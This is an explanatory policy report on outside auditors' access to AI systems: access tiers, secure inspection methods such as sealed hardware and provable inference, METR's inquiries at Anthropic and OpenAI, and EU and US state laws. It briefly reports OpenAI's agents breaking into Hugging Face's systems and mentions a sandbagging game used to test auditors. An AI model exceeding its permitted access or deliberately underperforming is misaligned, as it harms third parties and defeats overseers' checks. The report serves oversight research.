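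The auditor can make this check before training begins, when there is no trained model to query and a mistake is still easy to fix. They can also train small versions of the system to look for the cause of a problem. But they learn nothing definite about the deployed system, and the developer exposes what a rival would need to train an equivalent or better one. For a frontier developer, that risk outweighs the benefit of what the auditor learns. The proposals by Cen and colleagues, Brundage and colleagues, and Charnock and colleagues all include some access to the trained model.

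Developers may also remove information before they hand over records. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of systems that predict reoffending and healthcare coverage. The auditor estimated differences between groups from overall statistics or from individual records, with or without the model's outputs. Anonymising the records or reducing the information in them could strongly increase the error rate, even though estimating group differences is one of the simplest audit tasks. A rule that requires access to data should state what the developer may remove, and the auditor should check how the removal affects the result.

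### Rules on which objectives are allowed

Cen and colleagues warn auditors not to combine access to the training procedure with a fixed list of permitted objectives. They argue that no set of objectives is right for every system, and that the easiest way to satisfy such a rule may be to sacrifice performance on a rare but important group. They don't test this experimentally, but an example shows how it could happen.

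Suppose a rule requires hiring tools to maximise overall accuracy. The maker of the applicant tool tests two versions on 1,000 applications, 50 of them from people returning to work after a long illness.

| | Correct on the 50 returning applicants | Correct on the other 950 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 20 | 855 | 87.5% |
| Version B | 40 | 817 | 85.7% |

The rule requires version A, which is wrong about most of the returning applicants. A maker free to give those applicants more weight could choose version B.

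A fixed list can also permit harmful systems. In 2017, a regulator might well have approved the objective of promoting posts people interacted with, and Facebook's weighting of angry reactions served that aim. Because of model multiplicity, even a sensible objective can produce a tool that treats women unfairly. To prevent this, a regulator should limit the gap between men and women in the tool's recommendations and let the maker decide how to meet that limit.

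But the advice goes too far if it excludes narrow bans. No legitimate hiring tool needs an objective that rewards a larger gap between men and women, so a regulator could forbid such objectives with almost no downside. A ban makes more sense as a response to evidence of harm than as a guess about which objectives will be safe.

Regulators also need fixed rules about what developers disclose. Cen and colleagues advise against "strict rules on the information disclosed", but their example concerns the choice of objective. If developers could decide how much detail to give, Facebook could have said that its formula rewarded interaction without disclosing the multiplier. A better rule would require developers to disclose the full objective, including the weight of each term, and explain why they chose it.

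### Graded proposals

A regulator could require different levels of access from different companies. Cen and colleagues suggest tiers by company size but don't specify the cutoffs. Size is a reasonable guide to how much an audit should be allowed to cost, but it shouldn't decide which questions the audit covers. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that even their lightest audit, which they designed for frontier companies, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The lower figure is nearly 60 times the cost of training Puro-2B, the small model trained on gaming chips. A small company could answer the same questions with fewer tests and shorter documents.

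Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) cover the company as well as its models, so auditors interview staff and read records of decisions. Charnock and colleagues grade the access provided for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Each of their three Access Levels (ALs) combines access to the model, information about it and a minimum amount of time. Higher levels on both scales include what the lower ones provide.

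| Level | Trained model | Training data and procedure | Time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training | Topics included and excluded; areas covered by fine-tuning | At least 20 working days | Not stated |
| AL2 | Adds probabilities and fine-tuning | As for AL1 | At least 20 working days | Not stated |
| AL3 | Adds full internal activity and fine-tuning with any objective | Detailed breakdown of the datasets and how the developer made them | More than 20 working days | Not stated |
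| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions, with the raw scores behind each token | Statements by the company | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access | Parts of the data and samples of training logs | Months | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | White-box access | The data and detailed, verifiable logs | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | White-box access, with checks on the hardware | As for AAL-3, with records that reveal tampering | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

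The two scales do not match. For example, AAL-1 includes raw scores, but AL1 does not. Brundage and colleagues say that an AAL-2 audit can detect negligence and selective reporting of favourable results but not a hidden training run, while an AAL-3 audit can detect most concealment. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies. When they wrote in January 2026, no frontier company appeared to have given outside evaluators more information about training data than AL1 requires. As far as they knew, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model either.

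A single scale works badly when a question requires a lot of access to one part and little to the others. A copyright audit, for instance, may need the whole dataset but no internal access to the model. Charnock and colleagues allow for this by letting companies choose different levels for different kinds of access. But a company that chooses the levels can steer the audit away from its faults, so the regulator or the auditor should choose them. Brundage and colleagues add that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as standards for financial audits already allow.

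Audit requirements should also set a minimum amount of time. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four people working full time have 160 hours in a week, and the team in the sandbagging game spent that long to classify one model in five correctly. An auditor with so little time could not make much use of a large dataset either.

### Comparison of the combinations

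Queries, written disclosures and a complete set of internal test results provide a lot of evidence while exposing little, so regulators could reasonably require all three in most audits of how a system behaves. The other combinations expose more and are worth requiring for narrower questions.

| Combination | What an auditor can learn only by combining the parts | What it exposes | Who proposes it | When to require it |
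|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box access with written disclosures on data and procedure | Whether a harm fits a choice the developer describes; whether the description fits the model's behaviour | Little beyond what customers can see | Cen and colleagues; similar to AL1 and AAL-1 | In most audits of behaviour |
| Black-box access with the objective and internal test results | Whether the developer knew of a fault or reported only its best results | The objective, and possibly weaknesses in the safeguards | The AEF-1 standard, in similar form | In most audits of behaviour, with all results and not a selection |
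| Weights with training data | Which examples may explain something found inside the model | An exact copy of the model, and data for the next one | Brundage and colleagues, at AAL-3 and above | When there is reason to suspect a hidden objective or planted data |
| Weights with fine-tuning | What the model could do at most, and how its internals change when training reveals an ability | An exact copy, unless the weights stay with the developer | Casper and colleagues; Charnock and colleagues, at AL3 | For dangerous abilities, starting with fine-tuning on the developer's machines |
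| Data and procedure without the model | Whether the developer corrected faults in the data | What a rival needs to train an equivalent or a successor | None of the graded proposals | Before training, or when the question concerns only how the developer built the system |

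## Ways to inspect the parts without being able to take a copy

Much of the risk in these combinations comes from handing over files, but an auditor can often examine a file without keeping a copy. An auditor who reads the applicant tool's training code on the maker's laptop sees the training procedure but leaves without the code, the records or the weights. In principle, an auditor could examine all four parts this way and still be unable to rebuild the system.

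Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven security risks of letting outsiders evaluate closed models: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that outlasts the evaluation. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and consulted 39 experts. Keeping files on the developer's machines helps most against theft, accidental exposure and lingering access. It helps less against reconstruction, because evaluators can remember how a system works.

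Hurel and colleagues rate these risks separately for six kinds of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure. They recommend familiar security principles, such as giving evaluators only the access they need, ending it on a set date, and planning as if someone will break in.

### Working on the developer's premises

The simplest method is for the auditor to work in the developer's offices, using a computer and an account that the developer lends them. The developer blocks downloads and logs the files the auditor opens. The six METR employees at Anthropic, for example, use Anthropic's equipment in its offices.

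Letting auditors view files only on a screen protects large files well. If the screen shows 5,000 characters at once, someone with a hidden camera would need more than five million photographs to capture a model with seven billion weights. But the settings of a training run might fit in a single photograph.

The developer also doesn't have to rely on the auditor's own security. METR (2026) reported two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and used it heavily. In May, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and invested more in security.

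On-site work requires little from the developer beyond supervision. It is harder on the auditor, who may not be able to use their own tools and must trust the developer's computer to show them the real files. The developer can also infer what the auditor suspects from the log of what they open, so a dishonest developer could change the files in a folder before the auditor reaches it. An auditor can make this harder by recording the signatures of all the relevant files on the first day and checking them again later.

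### Splitting the parts among auditors

A developer could give each part to a different auditor, so that none has both the training data and the training procedure, and have a coordinator combine their findings. But whoever holds the weights can still copy the model, so that auditor should work on the developer's premises. Splitting also makes it more likely that at least one part leaks.

The auditors can no longer follow a lead from one part to another. Suppose the auditor with the weights finds that the applicant tool reacts strongly to part-time work. They can't search the past applications, so they must ask a colleague what share of part-time applicants the recruiters hired. This works if they know what to ask. An auditor with the weights who could also read the records might notice something that neither of them had thought of.

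The auditors also need to know that their parts belong to the same system. The auditor with the training logs can share the dataset signature recorded in them, and the auditor with the data can compute the signature of the files they received. If the two signatures match, the logs refer to the same dataset. A match doesn't prove that the developer trained on that dataset, and someone would have to rerun training segments to check.

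### Running the auditor's code beside the data

An auditor can write a program, have the developer run it on the data, and receive only the results. For a bias audit of the applicant tool, the results could be how many men and women applied and how many of each the tool recommended.

The developer can run the auditor's program and limit the size of the results. If each run may return 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each, copying out the 112 billion bits of a seven-billion-weight model would take 3.5 million runs. A short secret, such as a learning rate, fits in a single number, so the developer also has to read the program before running it. This shows the developer the auditor's test in advance.

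Even averages can expose personal data. Suppose 1,000 past applicants have an average performance rating of 3.4120, and the average without one woman is 3.4134. The totals are 3,412 and about 3,410, so anyone allowed to request both averages can work out that her rating was 2.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each result. The noise is large enough that including or excluding one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>, where a smaller ε means more privacy. For a count of people, a common method adds noise with a standard deviation of

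√2 / ε.

With ε = 1, the noise added to a count is about 1.4 people. In a group of 390 women, it shifts the recommendation rate by about 0.4 percentage points, much less than the ordinary sampling error of 2.5 points. In a group of 20, the shift is about seven points, so the method is least accurate for the smallest minorities. The developer must also limit repeated requests, because an auditor who received the same count many times could average out the noise.

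The auditor can ask for the dataset's signature before sending the program, so that the developer can't tailor the data to the test. But the auditor still has to trust the developer to run the program as written and report the result truthfully.

### Sealed hardware

Some chips can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose memory the chip encrypts so that the machine's owner can't read it. An audit could use one as follows:

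1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program and compute its signature.
2. The chip loads the program, computes the signature of what it loaded, and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This step is called attestation.
3. Both sides check the signed result. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights or data, and the auditor sends in encrypted test questions.
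4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

This hides the weights from the auditor and the test questions from the developer, so the developer can't train a model to pass the test.

The extra computation is modest. Liu and Sharma's sealed checks of training runs, for example, added at most 19% to training time. The two sides need to examine the agreed program closely, because a mistake in it could release the weights or produce a meaningless result.

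Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone who can physically open the machine. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from sealed environments on Intel and AMD server chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, which employees of the company under audit would have if the machine were in its data centre. A site that neither side controls would be safer.

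Attestation also covers only the program and machine used in the test. To link the result to the product, the auditor has to compare the signature of the tested weights with that of the weights serving customers.

### ZkAudit

A cryptographic proof can let anyone check a claim by calculation instead of trusting a machine. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the maker of the applicant tool could prove, without showing any applications, that 40% of its training examples came from women.

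Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, designed a protocol called ZkAudit that applies this to both data and weights. It begins with commitments. A commitment works like a file signature, but it is designed so that nobody can learn the file's contents from it. The protocol has four steps:

1. The developer publishes commitments to the training data and to the finished weights.
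2. It publishes a proof that training on the committed data produced the committed weights.
3. The auditor chooses a function *F* of the data or the model, such as the share of examples from women or the gap in recommendation rates.
4. The developer computes *F* privately and publishes the answer with a proof that it is correct.

A copyright holder could use this to find out whether a developer trained on their work, without the two sides having to agree on a trusted auditor. If the proof in the second step covers the whole run from its starting weights, it also shows that the developer didn't add even one undeclared example, which spot checks of training segments usually can't show.

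The developer has to disclose the model's structure and at least the outline of the training algorithm, because a checker has to know which calculation the proof covers. This is a poor fit for a frontier developer, whose training procedure is probably its most sensitive information, but it suits a company that uses standard methods and wants to protect its records, like the maker of the applicant tool.

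The proof also can't show that the data is accurate. If the maker changed past performance ratings before committing to the dataset, every later proof would be valid for the false ratings.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues demonstrated the protocol on simple recommendation systems and MobileNet v2 image classifiers, and reported little or no loss of accuracy. The standard MobileNet v2 has about 3.5 million weights and is small enough to run on a phone. A large language model has many thousands of times as many weights, and training it takes far more steps, each of which the proof must cover.

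### FlashProve and provable inference

Proving how a model answered is easier than proving how a developer trained it. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* described FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a given response. Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with future limits on the pace of AI development.

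Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, points out that an outside evaluator normally can't confirm that the model it tested is the one serving customers. The evaluator can confirm this if it tests a committed model and customers' answers come with proofs for the same commitment. The proofs would also stop a developer from answering a query with the model's output for a different input, which the simulated auditors of Goyal and colleagues found hard to detect.

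The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, more than 100,000 times as many as the standard MobileNet v2. About 17 billion of them are active for each token. A single H100 chip, together with 24 processor cores, can prove about 110 tokens per second. Before the first proof, the prover spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests.

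Pogorelec reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. The overhead compared with running the model normally was about 72x per chip, and about 94x under the heaviest load tested.

Generating proofs for every customer request is too expensive, but generating them for an audit is affordable. Proving 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens takes about eight chip-hours, or $16 at $2 per chip-hour. The proofs fill 56 gigabytes, and checking them one after another takes about 14 hours.

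An auditor who only wants to know whether the developer serves the tested model needs even fewer proofs. Suppose the developer secretly uses a cheaper model for 10% of requests. By the same formula as for training segments, proofs for 29 randomly chosen replies give a 95% chance of catching it, and producing them takes less than five minutes on one chip. This works only if the auditor picks from replies the developer has already sent, and the developer can't recognise the auditor's requests. The prover must also reproduce the replies exactly, which the usual rounding differences could prevent.

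This approach still requires trust in the software. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove three properties of the protocol: an honest provider can always produce a valid proof, a dishonest one can't pass off a false statement as true, and the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true. But according to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system. The prover has no formal checks. If the verifier is sound, a bug in the prover can't make a false statement pass, but it could leak information about the weights, so the developer bears that risk.

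FlashProve covers a model's answers but not its training. If proving a training run had the same overhead, the seven-billion-parameter run that costs $117,000 would cost about $8.4 million, and a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about $10 billion. The real overhead could differ a lot, because training involves calculations that aren't used in answering. At prices close to these, an auditor of a frontier model has to rely on spot checks or sealed hardware to verify how the developer trained it.

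| Method | What it keeps from the auditor | Main cost | What someone still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the developer's premises | Copies of large files | Supervision, and loss of the auditor's own tools | The auditor's discretion and the developer's computers |
| Splitting the parts | The parts that other auditors hold | Several teams and missed leads | Auditors not to pool what they have |
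| Auditor's code beside the data | Individual records | Less accurate results for small groups | The developer to run the code as written |
| Sealed hardware | Weights and data | A modest slowdown and a close review of the program | The chip's manufacturer and anyone who can open the machine |
| Cryptographic proofs | Weights and data, but not the structure | About 72 times the computing for answers; training proofs only for small models | The verifier's code, and that the committed data is true |

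### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The more technical methods work for questions that an auditor can write as a program. Many questions about a developer's conduct can't be written that way, because the evidence is in documents and in what employees say. For example, METR sent people to find out how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research.

METR's team was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and worked the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

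According to a METR list quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the material Anthropic showed METR included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up work, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models.

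The list doesn't include a model's weights or its training data. METR saw a great deal about the training procedure and its results. It could not have rebuilt a model from that information, but it didn't need to for this question.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Its main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

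METR also learned details about the speed-up from AI that the public could not have found out. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up as significant but not yet a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR used numbers in that version to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator.

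METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An auditor limited to queries and published documents would have had little basis for questioning Anthropic's wording.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

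### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR had done a much smaller inquiry at OpenAI that August, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal and colleagues describe it as the only external investigation of the break-in. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

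| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How much AI speeds up the company's research | How the company's agents behaved in the break-in |
| Working time | About 28 person-weeks | Less than 4 person-weeks |
| Access to the main models | None to unreleased models, and none requested | No queries |
| Company's right to redact | Any non-public information | Any non-public information |
| Published evidence | Most of the most informative evidence removed | Enough, according to a METR researcher, for careful readers to judge for themselves |

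Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a careful reader of the OpenAI report could interpret it about as well as she could, although METR had not published its prompts or code. She was judging her own organisation's work, but anyone can test her claim by reading the report.

The same right to redact therefore had very different effects, probably because the inquiries covered different subjects. A record of how agents attacked another company's systems is embarrassing but teaches a competitor little about training. Evidence of why models are improving faster may be exactly what a competitor wants. With only two inquiries at two companies, other explanations remain possible, such as different attitudes to publication.

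The OpenAI inquiry was open, but it was also limited in scope. Eighteen person-days is not much for seven questions, and because the questions were fixed in advance, the researchers may have had little freedom to pursue anything unexpected.

### What evaluators remember

On-site work greatly reduces the risk that an evaluator will copy a model, but evaluators still remember what they read and hear. METR began assessing Anthropic in the same month as its inquiry at OpenAI. On 16 November, less than three weeks after METR finished at Anthropic, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists METR among them.

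METR tries to contain this by limiting what its own staff know. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, including which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename. This should reduce accidental leaks, and it limits what a dishonest employee could sell. But a researcher who moves from one company's project to another's will still remember what they learned on the first.

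### The dispute over publication

If evaluators can see secrets but not take copies, they and the developer argue instead over what the evaluators may publish, as Reuters found in October. Besides its commercial reasons for withholding material, Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors. It said its cuts to METR's report were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

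According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on similar grounds. This defense goes beyond protecting trade secrets, because Anthropic's chief executive has called for slower AI development, and publishing methods that speed up research would work against that.

But Anthropic decided what to remove, and the removed evidence is relevant to how close the company was to a threshold in its own safety policy. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

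METR's terms give readers some protection because they let METR say whether the company redacted anything and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Its Anthropic report also includes a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell which conclusions have published support and which rest on METR's word.

These disclosures don't cover every cut. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on an earlier pilot with several companies, says that some interesting supporting details were cut without any note in the text. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer can depend on it for access. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies, and it had offered them the option of leaving the pilot silently for the same reason.

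Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. She accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks outsiders shouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence would let other scientists form their own views and expose evaluators who were incompetent or too friendly to a company. It would also let AI companies learn from each other's safety practices.

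That last benefit is close to what Anthropic fears. But Cotra has safety methods in mind, while Anthropic is worried about methods that speed up research, so a report could often include the safety methods and leave out those that speed up research. METR's assessment was a hard case because the speed of research was itself the risk.

Other critics object to the access as well as the redactions. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported on a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for placing evaluators inside the two companies. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's November pilot was much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised. Mowshowitz agreed, though he praised the choice of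 assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes.

Outsiders would rely less on the evaluator if they could repeat its tests, but this is hard to arrange for an unreleased model. With proofs like FlashProve's, a developer could commit to an internal model and prove that its answers to a public benchmark came from that model. Anyone could then confirm the score without seeing the weights. Such proofs can't verify an interview or a judgement about why research has become faster.

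For evidence of that kind, a second confidential reader is more practical. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full METR report, much as the British committee asked for a confidential copy. Another independent evaluator could also read the redacted evidence and say publicly whether it supports METR's conclusions. The public would still have to take experts at their word, but it would hear from two groups instead of one, and only a few more people would know the secrets.

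Developers could also agree to publish the redacted evidence after a fixed period, so that readers could check whether METR had judged it well. If algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, a year-old training method is worth much less to a competitor than a current one. But readers would see the evidence too late to influence decisions about those models, so delayed publication can only supplement confidential review.

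## What laws and company commitments grant auditors

METR saw what Anthropic agreed to show it, and Anthropic could have refused. Some laws require developers to give access, but mostly to public authorities. Under these laws, an independent auditor gets access only by working for such an authority or by being hired for an audit the law requires.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on access. It treats hiring as a high-risk use of AI, so the applicant tool would fall under the strictest requirements if its maker sold it in Europe. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their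 own safety laws, such as toys. Until those dates, an examiner has no high-risk requirements to enforce, so the access rights that go with them have little practical effect.

National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, get the training data first. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the current text of that provision, a developer must give them full access to its documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, as far as their task requires. Source code is harder to get. The authority must give reasons and meet two conditions:

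- it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the requirements;
- tests and checks based on the data and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

The article doesn't mention weights. To find out whether the applicant tool disadvantages women, an authority has to test the finished tool, because the data and code can't show this. General EU product law lets authorities obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and Article 74 lets them do this remotely. An official could therefore open an ordinary customer account and submit applications that differ only in the first name. The maker would find it hard to fake the answers, because it couldn't tell the official from any other customer.

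The tool's maker may also have built it on another company's general-purpose model and know little about it. If so, the European Commission's *Article 75* lets the national authority ask for help from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The office must respond within 30 days with any information it considers relevant.

Some high-risk systems also need approval before they go on sale from a notified body, a testing organisation designated by a national authority. The developer normally chooses and pays the body, which makes it an external auditor in Cen and Alur's terms. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out what the body may see. The body starts with the technical documentation, which describes the training methods and the design, and has full access to the datasets where it needs them. It can demand further tests, run its own, and visit the premises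 where the developer builds the system. It gets the trained model with its parameters only as a last resort, and that access is subject to EU law on trade secrets.

An authority that wants source code must show that other checks are exhausted *or* insufficient, while a notified body that wants the model must have exhausted all other reasonable means *and* found them insufficient. The authority could therefore argue that the other checks are insufficient without running them first, on the grounds that a compliant developer and a non-compliant one would supply the same data, documents and test results. The notified body would have to try every other reasonable means first, even if it could see from the start that none would work.

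Unlike most proposals for audits, EU law gives auditors access to the training data before it lets them query the trained model, because the Act sets quality requirements for the data itself. If the data fails them, the notified body refuses the certificate, and the developer must retrain the system before applying again. This order is hard on a company like the maker of the applicant tool, whose hiring records are its most valuable secret, whereas a frontier developer would probably rather show its data than its weights.

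Article 43 of the Act lets makers of hiring tools assess their own compliance. The applicant tool would therefore not go through a notified body, and no outsider would have to examine it before employers start using it.

### The AI Office's own inspections

With some exceptions, the Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines, and of systems whose developer also trained the underlying model, such as a frontier company's own chatbot.

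For these systems, the office has all the powers of a national authority and several more, listed in *Article 75a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine data and other material, question staff, and take copies. The office can order a company to provide access to a system and explain how it works. It can also appoint independent external auditors to help.

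The right to take copies is unusual, since most arrangements for outside auditors are designed to prevent copying. The right of entry covers only premises in the EU, so officials could not use it to enter an office in San Francisco. The power to order access to a system has no such limit in the text, and is probably more useful than the right of entry when a company keeps its weights in the United States.

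A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, already requires the largest platforms to undergo a yearly independent audit and to give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. These audits check whether platforms meet their duties under that law, such as assessing the risks that their recommendations create.

### General-purpose models

The Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The AI Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows evaluations for two purposes. The office can run one to check whether a developer complies with the Act, but only if it has already asked for information and found the answers insufficient. It can also run one to investigate systemic risks,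 meaning risks large enough to matter across the EU, without requesting information first.

Article 92 itself mentions only access through a programming interface and other technical means, "including source code". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. Under this regulation the Commission can demand:

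- the source code and the weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it;
- any access that the developer's own employees have.

The regulation also addresses some practical ways a developer could obstruct an audit. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for access, so a developer can't make it too slow to use. It can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the examiners do. An auditor on a developer's premises usually has no such protection.

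The list does not mention training data. A developer could argue that the Commission may demand access only to the model, and that the data is not part of it. The Commission could reply that the list is open-ended, and that some of the developer's employees can open the data. The Commission has the better argument when an evaluation clearly needs the data, because the developer must provide access to all elements of the model that the evaluation requires. A court may still have to decide whether training data is an element of the model. The Commission can also demand information about the data under Article 91, but a description would not let an examiner search for planted examples or pirated books.

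The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against METR and similar groups, which know frontier companies well because they have worked with them under agreements. Such contracts don't automatically exclude an evaluator, but a company could cite them to object to one it disliked.

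Companies cannot refuse access to protect trade secrets, but the experts may request only what they strictly need. They must keep what they see confidential and maintain security measures, and the Commission can end the appointment of anyone who fails to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

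### The Illinois audit law

Illinois has the first US state law that requires audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, and the audits start on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The law covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must hire an independent third party to audit it every year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty rises from $1 million to $3 million after a company's first violation.

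The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed ten days before the legislature passed the bill, gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has to publish. It doesn't name any of the four parts. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* confirms that the enacted law has requirements on access, retention and publication. Anyone drafting an audit contract should take the exact wording from the enacted text, *Public Act 104-0538*.

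Under this wording, how much an auditor can see depends on the purpose of the audit, which is to check whether the developer follows the safety framework that the law requires it to publish. If the developer promises in the framework that only 20 employees can open the weights of an unreleased model, the auditor needs the list of accounts and the access logs, but not the weights. If the developer promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, the auditor needs the test reports and perhaps the ability to repeat some tests. It is hard to think of a promise that an auditor would need the complete training data to check.

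In return, the developer can require the auditor to sign a confidentiality agreement and do all reading on the developer's premises, and it can restrict copying and even note-taking. Limits on copying make sense for weights and code. A ban on notes is harder to defend, because the auditor has to write a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls and will make mistakes if it relies on memory after several weeks of reading.

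The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, but can first remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. Even the attorney general gets the report with redactions. As with METR's report on Anthropic, outsiders may see the conclusions without the best evidence for them. But the amendment requires the developer to describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing what it removed. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information they reviewed, so readers should learn roughly what access the auditor had.

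The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations may leave out important models. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. The amendment applies the framework only to a company's models above the threshold, so an audit could cover one of a developer's models but not a newer, more capable one.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to similar companies but don't require an audit. They require developers to assess their risks, publish how they manage them and report serious incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the Illinois law, which doesn't rely only on what developers write about themselves. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must report how far they were involved with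 each new frontier model. A company that gave an outside evaluator a week of queries would meet these requirements by disclosing that.

These disclosures can still help an auditor who has obtained access some other way. A published framework gives the auditor criteria to check, and the Illinois law uses it for this purpose. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), the three states' obligations are closely aligned apart from the audit. A company could therefore write one framework for all three and have the Illinois auditor check it.

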